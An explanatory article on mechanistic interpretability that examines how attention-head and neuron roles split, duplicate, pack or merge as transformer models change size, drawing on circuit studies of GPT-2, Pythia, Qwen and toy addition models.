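# How learned mechanisms split or merge as neural networks change size

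## Circuits, units, roles and the dimensions of model size

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers pick out parts of a trained network, work out what each part does, and test their explanation by interfering with those parts. The most detailed explanations are of small language models, some with little more than a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A larger network has more parts, and often parts of a different size. Several of its parts may therefore share a job that one part does in a small model, or one part may take on that job along with others. Such changes would affect whether findings from small models hold for the far larger ones that people use.

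A *unit* is a part of a network that a researcher can examine or remove on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron or a feature. A *role* is the job a unit does within a computation, such as copying a name to the end of a sentence.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

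Between input and output, every position carries a vector, the *residual stream*, whose length *d* is the model's width. The stream begins as a numerical code for the token and passes through a series of layers, each consisting of an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at the end is therefore a sum:

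final stream = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and later layers receive only what earlier ones have written into it. Transformers lend themselves to circuit analysis in large part because components add their outputs to the stream, which lets a researcher isolate what one component contributed.

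Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and it adds their outputs. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at this and every earlier position. It converts the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one, averages the values by those weights, and writes the result into the residual stream through an output matrix. The query and key matrices therefore determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two halves are separable and that researchers can study them one at a time.

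An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and maps the result back to width *d*. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. A block typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore use *features* as their unit instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations, often a direction, whose strength predicts the presence of a concept and affects the model's behaviour towards it. Features can outnumber neurons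 if they overlap, which is called superposition.

### Circuits and the tests for them

A *circuit* is the smallest set of connected units found to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The task must have inputs, expected outputs and a measure of success. Researchers mainly use three procedures to find and test circuits.

*Ablation* removes a unit's contribution to see what the model loses. The crudest version sets the unit's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the unit's average output as a constant. This may be why Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead replaced the unit's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This mean ablation removes what varies between sentences and keeps what they have in common.

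*Patching* replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. If patching a single unit changes the answer, that unit carried information about the difference between the two inputs. Path patching is narrower: it changes what one head sends to chosen targets and holds the other heads fixed, which excludes effects that pass through intermediate heads.

Researchers test a whole circuit for *faithfulness* by corrupting everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, for example, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

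### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard worked example is a sentence that a language model has to finish: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, produces this answer. On sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all sentences was 3.56.

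A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does this with 26 of the model's 144 heads, and these 26 fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
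| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

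The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head directly to the logits and found three heads with a large positive effect. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads "name movers". They then looked for the heads that shape the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads.

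The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals: which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences in which one signal was intact and the other was scrambled or reversed. The resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each term is +1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, so the circuit relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared.

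The induction heads in the table also appear well beyond this task. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, so after A B … A, it makes B more probable. It needs another head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token into the next position. At the second A, the induction head can then find the position preceded by A and copy the token there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined such heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where they must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise its logit.

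In the names task, the output of the same heads serves as a position signal instead of directly predicting the next word. We therefore can't reliably infer a head's role in a particular circuit from its best-known role.

With all other heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads in the circuit retain 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers and a few weaker heads, came about as close to the full model. Its shortcomings appear only when more heads are ablated. When the researchers ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, was responsible, but did not establish the cause.

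For this reason they added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. It failed badly on sets chosen by a search for gaps, where the disagreement reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The circuit also doesn't account for the MLPs. Ablating the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the names, and so does ablating all the later ones together, although most of them have little effect individually. The count of 26 heads therefore depends on the criterion, and comparing counts between models of different sizes means little unless the criterion stays the same.

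### What "bigger" can mean

A transformer can grow in at least five ways: more layers, a wider residual stream, wider MLPs, more heads per layer, or larger heads. Together these dimensions set its *capacity*, the room it has for separate roles, but they are not interchangeable. Induction heads need two attention layers in sequence, so widening a one-layer model cannot produce them. Widening the MLPs adds neurons but no attention heads.

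Heads are where confusion comes most easily. In the usual design,

head dimension = width / number of heads

Each attention head has four matrices (query, key, value and output), each of size *d* × (*d*/*H*), where *d* is the width, *H* is the number of heads and *d*/*H* is the head dimension. Together the heads have 4 × *H* × *d* × (*d*/*H*) = 4*d*² parameters, so adding heads at fixed width makes each head smaller without adding parameters. For example, a layer of width 768 can have 12 heads of dimension 64 or 24 heads of dimension 32. With 24 heads, more roles can have their own head, but each head uses half as many numbers to compare positions and carries half as many from one position to another.

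Real model families change several of these quantities at once. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a set of language models for research on scale, all trained on the same data in the same order. The last two columns here follow from the published shapes.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head dimension | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 |
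| 410M | 24 | 1024 | 16 | 64 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 2048 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2048 | 16 | 128 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 5120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 |

Going from 410M to 1B doubles the width, removes a third of the layers, cuts the total number of heads to a third, and makes each head four times as large. If three heads performed a role in the smaller model and one performed it in the larger, scale would be a poor explanation. The 410M and 1.4B models are a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of layers and heads, although the head dimension still doubles along with the width.

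Newer designs do not always set the head dimension to the width divided by the number of heads. According to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-4B has width 2560 and 32 query heads of dimension 128, whereas the formula would give 80. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes two series of models that scale their heads differently. One, modelled on Qwen3.5, fixes the head dimension of its full-attention layers at 256 and raises the number of query heads from 4 to 14 as the models grow. The other, modelled on OLMo3, raises the number of heads from 8 to 32 and keeps their dimension between 64 and 96.

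Many recent models also share keys and values between attention heads. A model that generates text has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which is slow. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed *grouped-query attention*, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. This is the same as ordinary multi-head attention if every query head has its own group, and the same as the older multi-query attention if all query heads share one group. In a large T5 model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

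Qwen3's dense models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The configurations in *BOSCH* (2026) show that more query heads share each key-value head as the models get larger. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the 8-billion model has 32 and 8, and the 14-billion model has 40 and 8. Query heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, but they use the same keys and values. Ablating one query head therefore removes only that head, while ablating a key-value head in the 14-billion model disrupts all five query heads that share it.

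Some models depart further from the standard transformer. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention. The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of a separate record of each one. Methods that start by identifying which token a head attends to cannot be applied to those layers unchanged.

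### The universality hypothesis

A finding about one network may hold for another if, as Olah and colleagues hypothesized in 2020, "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four different image models, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". In their view, if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing. Later work distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which models share a family of algorithms, from a strong form, in which they share specific features and circuits.

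The question is pressing for model size because detailed circuit work has stayed with small models. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis can scale poorly, since the relevant computation in a large model may be spread over many components. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived how induction heads form during training in a simplified two-layer transformer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still studies GPT-2 small and the names task.

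Researchers have often extended findings from small models to large ones by arguing that measurements change smoothly with size. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning (better prediction as the text gets longer) in small models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. They argued that, because the measurements change smoothly, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. That is reasonable, but the measurements could also change smoothly if a role moved from one head to several. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found that only a small set of heads acted directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

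## Five ways roles can be redistributed when size changes

When researchers report that a role "splits" as a model grows, they may mean that two heads each take a narrower part of the job, that both do the whole job, or that each supplies part of the same result. When they report that roles "merge", they may mean that one head does two unrelated jobs, or that it does one general job that covers both.

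A table with roles as rows and units as columns shows the differences. Each cell gives a unit's causal contribution, which is the share of a role that remains when a researcher ablates the other listed unit and leaves this one intact. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Relation | Role | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Continue a pattern after a one-token match | 1 | 0 |
| | Continue a pattern after a longer match | 0 | 1 |
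| Duplication | Continue a pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Superposition | Role A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| | Role B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| | Role C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Packing | Copy a digit | 1 | 0 |
| | Complete a web address | 1 | 0 |
| Abstraction | Give the next number | 1 | 0 |
| | Give the next month | 1 | 0 |

In *specialisation*, one broad role divides into narrower roles, each with its own unit. In *duplication*, several units perform the same role, so a single row has several full entries. In *superposition*, roles are spread across overlapping sets of units, and no role has its own unit. In *packing*, one unit performs several unrelated roles because there are too few units. In *abstraction*, a single, more general role replaces several narrow ones. Packing and abstraction produce the same numbers, so telling them apart requires more than the table.

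Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, a term that covers both packing and superposition. A packed role sits entirely in one unit, while a superposed role draws on several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition more strictly. Let the columns of a matrix *W* be the directions that represent the features. The features are in superposition if *W*ᵀ*W* is not invertible, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

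Two features that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a pair of neurons are not in superposition. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature without interference from the other. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways for a unit to be polysemantic without superposition. Partial entries throughout a table therefore suggest superposition but don't prove it.

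The entries also depend on how the researcher ablates. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a copying task. The correct method removes a head's output before the output matrix mixes the heads' contributions, while the naive one intervenes afterward. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057.

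### Duplication and shared work

Duplication is easy to miss because removing one copy changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither was a cause.

The remedy is to compare single with joint ablation. Let *a* and *b* be the damage from ablating two units separately, and *j* the damage from ablating both:

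- If *j* is much larger than *a* + *b*, each unit can cover for the other, which points to duplication.
- If *j* is about equal to *a* + *b*, each unit adds its own part to the result. This is additive sharing.
- If *j* is smaller than *a* + *b*, the two ablations damage the same thing, for example because one unit depends on the other, or the units work against each other.

The comparison requires a measure on which independent contributions add up, as they nearly do for the logit difference. Accuracy is unsuitable because it can stay at 100% until the margin between the right and wrong answers falls to zero.

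In the names task, the backup name movers take over when the main name movers are missing, whereas true duplicates both work all the time. Philosophers call the backup case preemption. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the main unit and misses the backup, but that holds only if the backup is imperfect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that if the backup is good enough, removing either unit leaves the outcome unchanged. To find a backup, researchers have to ablate the main unit first and see which other units begin to matter.

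Several recent claims of redundancy fail the joint test. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, measures how far ablation shifts a model's output. It calls one pair of heads mutually substitutable backups, but ablating both had an effect of only 0.004, while the effects of ablating each alone added up to 0.019. At least one of the single effects must be 0.0095 or more, so ablating both heads did less than ablating the stronger one alone. The heads probably cancel each other out in part.

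In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), ablating one head of a chest X-ray classifier changed 5% of its predictions, and ablating three heads changed 10%. The paper concludes that several heads carry the same misleading signal. But the comparison omits the effect of ablating each of the other two heads alone, so the 10% can't be compared with the sum of the three individual effects. The ablations also disrupted predictions for images without the signal at least as often as for images with it. *MJev-Spatial* (2026) finds that 16 heads largely agree on the answer and infers that they are redundant. However, none of them passed a preset test for being dispensable, and the study did not try removing them together.

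*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides a better example. Its small transformer had three previous token heads, which induction heads depend on. Any one of them was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Above-chance performance is a low standard, so the three heads overlap but may not be full duplicates. Mueller expected additive sharing to be the usual case, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous duplicates in a large language model.

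### Damage to one role or several

Heads with the same label may still specialise. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, which look like duplicates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested them on random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths. Head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that should come next even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on that token after a one-token match, but more than 0.7 when the match was longer.

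The researchers then took long matches from real text and corrupted them so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Only head 5.1 is specialised, however, since head 5.5 also responds to long matches. The two heads could still be duplicates on those inputs, and the only way to find out would be to ablate them together.

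Demonstrating packing requires showing that ablating one unit damages several unrelated roles. Kissane and colleagues did this for head 10.2. They used one set of prompts that required copying a digit from earlier in the text and another that required completing a web address. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on both sets more than ablating any other head in the same layer. The result doesn't rule out superposition, because other heads may also contribute to both roles.

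They also estimated that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do at least two tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a few entries from a learned dictionary, and inspected the ten features it attributed most strongly to each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. The estimate depends on the researchers' judgement about the features' labels, which they checked by ablation for head 10.2 but not for every head.

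Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, classified the attention heads of BERT, an older Google language model, by what they attend to. On average, 70.9% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as heads that attend to nearby words. Grammatically related words are usually close together, so a head can get both labels for a single attention pattern. Testing heads on sentences where the related words are far apart would distinguish the two behaviors.

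### Addition with two, three and four heads

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two five-digit numbers and varied the number of attention heads. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must work out carries before it reaches the digits that cause them.

Addition can be divided into smaller tasks. Base Add sums two digits and keeps the last digit of the result. Make Carry 1 checks whether the sum reaches 10. Make Sum 9 checks whether the sum is exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right would pass through to the next digit.

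In 54321 + 77779 = 132100, the thousands digit is 2. On their account of the three-head model, one head reads the thousands pair, 4 and 7, and supplies the base sum, 1. A second reads the hundreds pair, 3 and 7, and signals a carry. The third reads the tens pair, 2 and 7, and signals that this pair produces no carry by itself. That signal would matter only if the hundreds pair added up to 9. The MLP combines the signals into the answer, 2. At the next step, each head moves one pair to the right.

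| Heads | Attention pattern | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A single head attends to several digit pairs | No result given |
| 3 | Each head attends to a different pair | Ablating any head raises the loss |
| 4 | Two heads attend to exactly the same pairs | Ablating either of the two raises the loss |

The three-head model has the best evidence. On questions without carries, ablating either of two heads raised the loss only from 0.05 to 0.08, while ablating the third raised it to 3.7. In an appendix, the third head's place is taken by a different head and the loss is 4.7, but a single head still accounts for nearly all the damage. We would expect this role-specific damage if the heads specialise. However, Quirke and Barez chose three heads for their main analysis because the attention pattern was clearest, so the tidy result is partly due to selection.

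The interpretation of the two-head model as packing is based only on its attention pattern. A head that reads two digit pairs might be doing two jobs, or one job that needs both pairs, such as checking whether a carry passes through. Ablation results for each type of question would help distinguish these possibilities.

Quirke and Barez suggest that, in a model with four heads, two of the heads are "splitting" one logical task. The two are not perfect duplicates, since ablating either one raises the loss. That leaves at least three possibilities. Each head may add part of the same signal. They may be partial duplicates, each able to handle most questions alone. Or they may specialise, since the attention pattern shows only where a head reads, not what it copies. For example, one could extract the base sum from a pair of digits and the other the carry.

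A head's attention pattern is weak evidence of its role. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an ablation study of 48 heads in which some heads with clear patterns were dispensable and some with unclear patterns were critical.

Ablating both heads together and measuring the loss separately for each type of question would largely settle the matter. Quirke and Barez report only single ablations, so "a shared task" is the safer description. If the sharing were purely additive, it would fit none of the five relations, because one role would occupy two units without overlapping with any other role.

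A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), makes sharing more plausible. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and found that two heads share each Base Add in one six-digit addition model. They also found a clear case of duplication in a six-digit model that handles both operations, where three heads deliver the borrow that subtraction needs. Replacing all three heads' activations with those from another question changed the digit as predicted every time, but replacing any single head's activations had almost no effect.

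### Packing, abstraction and the choice of data

To distinguish packing from abstraction, we need a hypothesis about what the inputs have in common. For example, the image neuron that responds to cats and cars might detect sleek shapes, in which case other sleek objects should activate it too. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, no such shared feature explains this neuron's responses, as far as anyone can tell, which makes it a case of packing or superposition.

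Successor heads do better on this test. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a number from the representation that the head receives, then applied it to days, months, letters and number words. It gave the right value for 94 of 102 items. The inputs therefore share a property, their position in a sequence, which one general operation can use instead of a stored list of pairs. The generality has limits, since the researchers could not steer the head's output for days or letters by editing these position features.

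One network can contain both a general role shared across tasks and a separate role packed alongside it. In the six-digit model for addition and subtraction, Quirke and colleagues compared the directions that represent the borrow and the carry. Subtractions with positive and negative answers used nearly the same direction (a cosine of about 0.9), while the direction for addition was closer to a right angle to these (about 0.21). The two kinds of subtraction therefore look like one general role, with addition packed alongside. The evidence comes from a single model and training run.

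Whether a head looks like an abstraction or a packed head can also depend on the data used to test it. Gould and colleagues examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Completing sequences accounted for about 38% of the head's reduction in loss, more than any other behaviour they identified. But the head also completed acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copied earlier words, and favoured numbers larger than a number already in the text. The head looks like an abstraction when tested only on days and numbers, but on ordinary text that abstraction is one of several roles packed into it.

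Behaviours that look like separate roles can also turn out to be one. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers from the names task, and other work had described similar heads as "anti-induction" heads because they lower the score of a token that would continue a repeated pattern. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained both behaviours with one role. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

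To measure how much of the attention head's behaviour copy suppression explains, researchers removed everything else the head did. The reduced head retained 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions across a broad sample of web text. The head's separate labels had come from narrow datasets, each of which captured one instance of copy suppression. Comparisons between model sizes must therefore use the same broad sample of text for every model, or a head may appear to gain or lose a role only because the test changed.

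## Neurons: when width gives a feature a unit of its own

Packing and superposition both result from having too few units, yet theory and measurement both suggest that widening a network does not give every feature its own neuron. A larger network has more neurons with a single clear meaning, but they seem to make up a smaller share of the total.

### The capacity of a feature

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a layer should divide its limited width among features. Let *W*ᵢ be the vector that represents feature *i*. The capacity of the feature is

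*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself, so the denominator grows when other features' vectors overlap with *W*ᵢ. Capacity ranges from 0, for a feature without a vector, to 1, or a whole dimension, for a feature whose vector overlaps with no other feature's. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

If two features share one dimension, with *W*₁ = 1 and *W*₂ = −1, each has a capacity of 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. The split can be uneven. With *W*₁ = 2 and *W*₂ = −1, the capacities are 16/20 = 4/5 and 1/5.

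Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error caused by the even split. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the layer stores the first value minus the second. A positive result means feature 1 is present, and a negative result means feature 2 is. The readout fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the expected squared error is 2*p*². A layer that stored feature 1 alone and always treated feature 2 as absent would have an error of *p*. For features that occur 5% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Sharing gives the larger error once the features occur more than half the time.

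This works only with a non-linear readout, which can treat positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

Greater width makes it possible for a feature to have its own neuron but does not guarantee it. Capacity describes directions, which need not line up with neurons. For example, the perpendicular features (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a capacity of 1, but neither has its own neuron. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation put several features on one neuron, even in layers with enough room for every feature.

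### Dedicated, shared or dropped

If a little extra capacity would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving capacity from B to A improves the network. At the optimum, no such move remains, so all features with a fraction of a dimension have the same marginal gain, λ, which is the loss reduction per unit of added capacity. A feature whose gain exceeds λ at a full dimension gets exactly one, because it can't use more. A feature whose gain is below λ at zero capacity gets none.

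Features share only if capacity has diminishing returns. With increasing returns, it is better to give one feature a whole dimension than to give two features half each. Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model with squared activations and independent features, in which the returns depend on kurtosis, *k*. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong. At *k* = 3 or below, the most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none. Above 3, a feature of importance *v* receives

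*C* = (*k* − 1)/(*k* − 3) × *v*/λ − 2/(*k* − 3)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Importance here is the feature's weight in the output that the model has to reproduce.

For example, a feature that is present in about one input in six, with values spread evenly over a range, has a kurtosis of about 11. The formula then becomes *C* = 1.25*v*/λ − 0.25. The table lists the resulting capacities for seven features. λ is set so that the capacities add up to the width, which gives λ = 1 for two dimensions and λ = 0.5 for four.

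| Importance | Number of features | Capacity of each, width 2 | Capacity of each, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Doubling the width gives two more features a dimension of their own. The wider layer also represents four features that the narrower one dropped, and these share dimensions. The number of dedicated features and the number of shared features both rise, but no feature has split.

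*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds a related transition in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Only some features have a noticeable vector until the model reaches a critical width, above which all of them do.

How features share capacity depends on the architecture. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, many features have a capacity close to 1/2, presumably because they form opposite pairs like the one above. If such a pair lines up with a neuron, that neuron carries only those two features, which is packing. In the squared-activation model, all the sharing features overlap in one large group, and each is spread over many neurons. Two layers of the same width could therefore look quite different to a researcher who examines them neuron by neuron.

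There is also some evidence that the number of neurons matters separately from the number of parameters. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) splits neurons into several while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. In a controlled task built from logical clauses, the benefit of splitting generally grew with the number of clauses and often shrank as the number of neurons increased, as we would expect if clauses compete for neurons. Splitting neurons at random also helped in many cases, though less than splitting them by clause.

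### Sparse probes across the Pythia models

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features or their vectors, so Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from properties of text that people can label. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each property from at most *k* of a model's MLP neurons. If a probe works with one neuron, that neuron is a candidate for a dedicated unit, whereas a feature whose probe needs many neurons may be spread out. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, reducing *k* from 256 to 1.

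On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a single neuron as the models grew, while parts of speech and compound words showed little change. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the single neurons that detected them best.

Compound words show why a feature might keep sharing neurons even in a wider network. In the 1-billion-parameter model, three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given position, so these features never occur together. Sharing neurons therefore does the least harm here, and a wider network gains little from giving each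 phrase its own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that splitting partly explains the exceptions. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model. This example is a conjecture, as they did not trace one neuron in a small model to several in a larger one.

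A probe that needs several neurons is ambiguous. A probe for athletes might find neurons that each carry part of a superposed "athlete" feature, or it might find one neuron for each sport. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish these, since most athletes should activate only one sport neuron. This check doesn't help with a feature such as "living female footballer", because a model could represent it by combining separate neurons for living people, women and football, which would also be active together.

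Gurnee and colleagues also ablated single neurons that respond to French text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. The larger model depends less on the single neuron tested. This may be because it has several neurons for French in general, narrower neurons for different aspects of French, or other ways to predict the text. They don't report ablating several French neurons together, which could distinguish these possibilities.

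Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much sharper change in the same family. Fewer than 5% of their labelled concepts were active in Pythia models up to 160 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million. The concepts came from a dictionary trained on the 12-billion-parameter model, and the researchers rotated the smaller models' activations to match that model's. The jump may only reflect the size at which this rotation starts to work.

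### Neurons that recur in independent models

Probing requires researchers to choose the features in advance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by looking for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They call these Rosetta neurons. If two training runs produce the same neuron, it probably reflects something in the data.

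To compare two language models, the researchers ran both on the same text, about 10 million tokens. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. A pair counted as a match only if each neuron was the one in its model that correlated best with the other.

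The comparison covered four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Qwen2.5. The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and each comparison used models of similar size. The number of matched neurons, *R*, followed a power law in the number of neurons, *N*:

*R* = *c* × *N*^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. An exponent below 1 means that larger networks have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all neurons. At α = 0.6, a network with 50 times as many neurons has 50^0.6 ≈ 10 times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 would give about 7 and 15 times as many matched neurons.

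A larger network has more candidates for a match, so the trend might arise by chance. Dravid and colleagues tested this on untrained networks and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one model of each pair, so that the correlations were between responses to different inputs, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Models of different sizes may also have seen different amounts of text. To control for this, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed. The results are from after 300 billion tokens, with the shares calculated from the counts.

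| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

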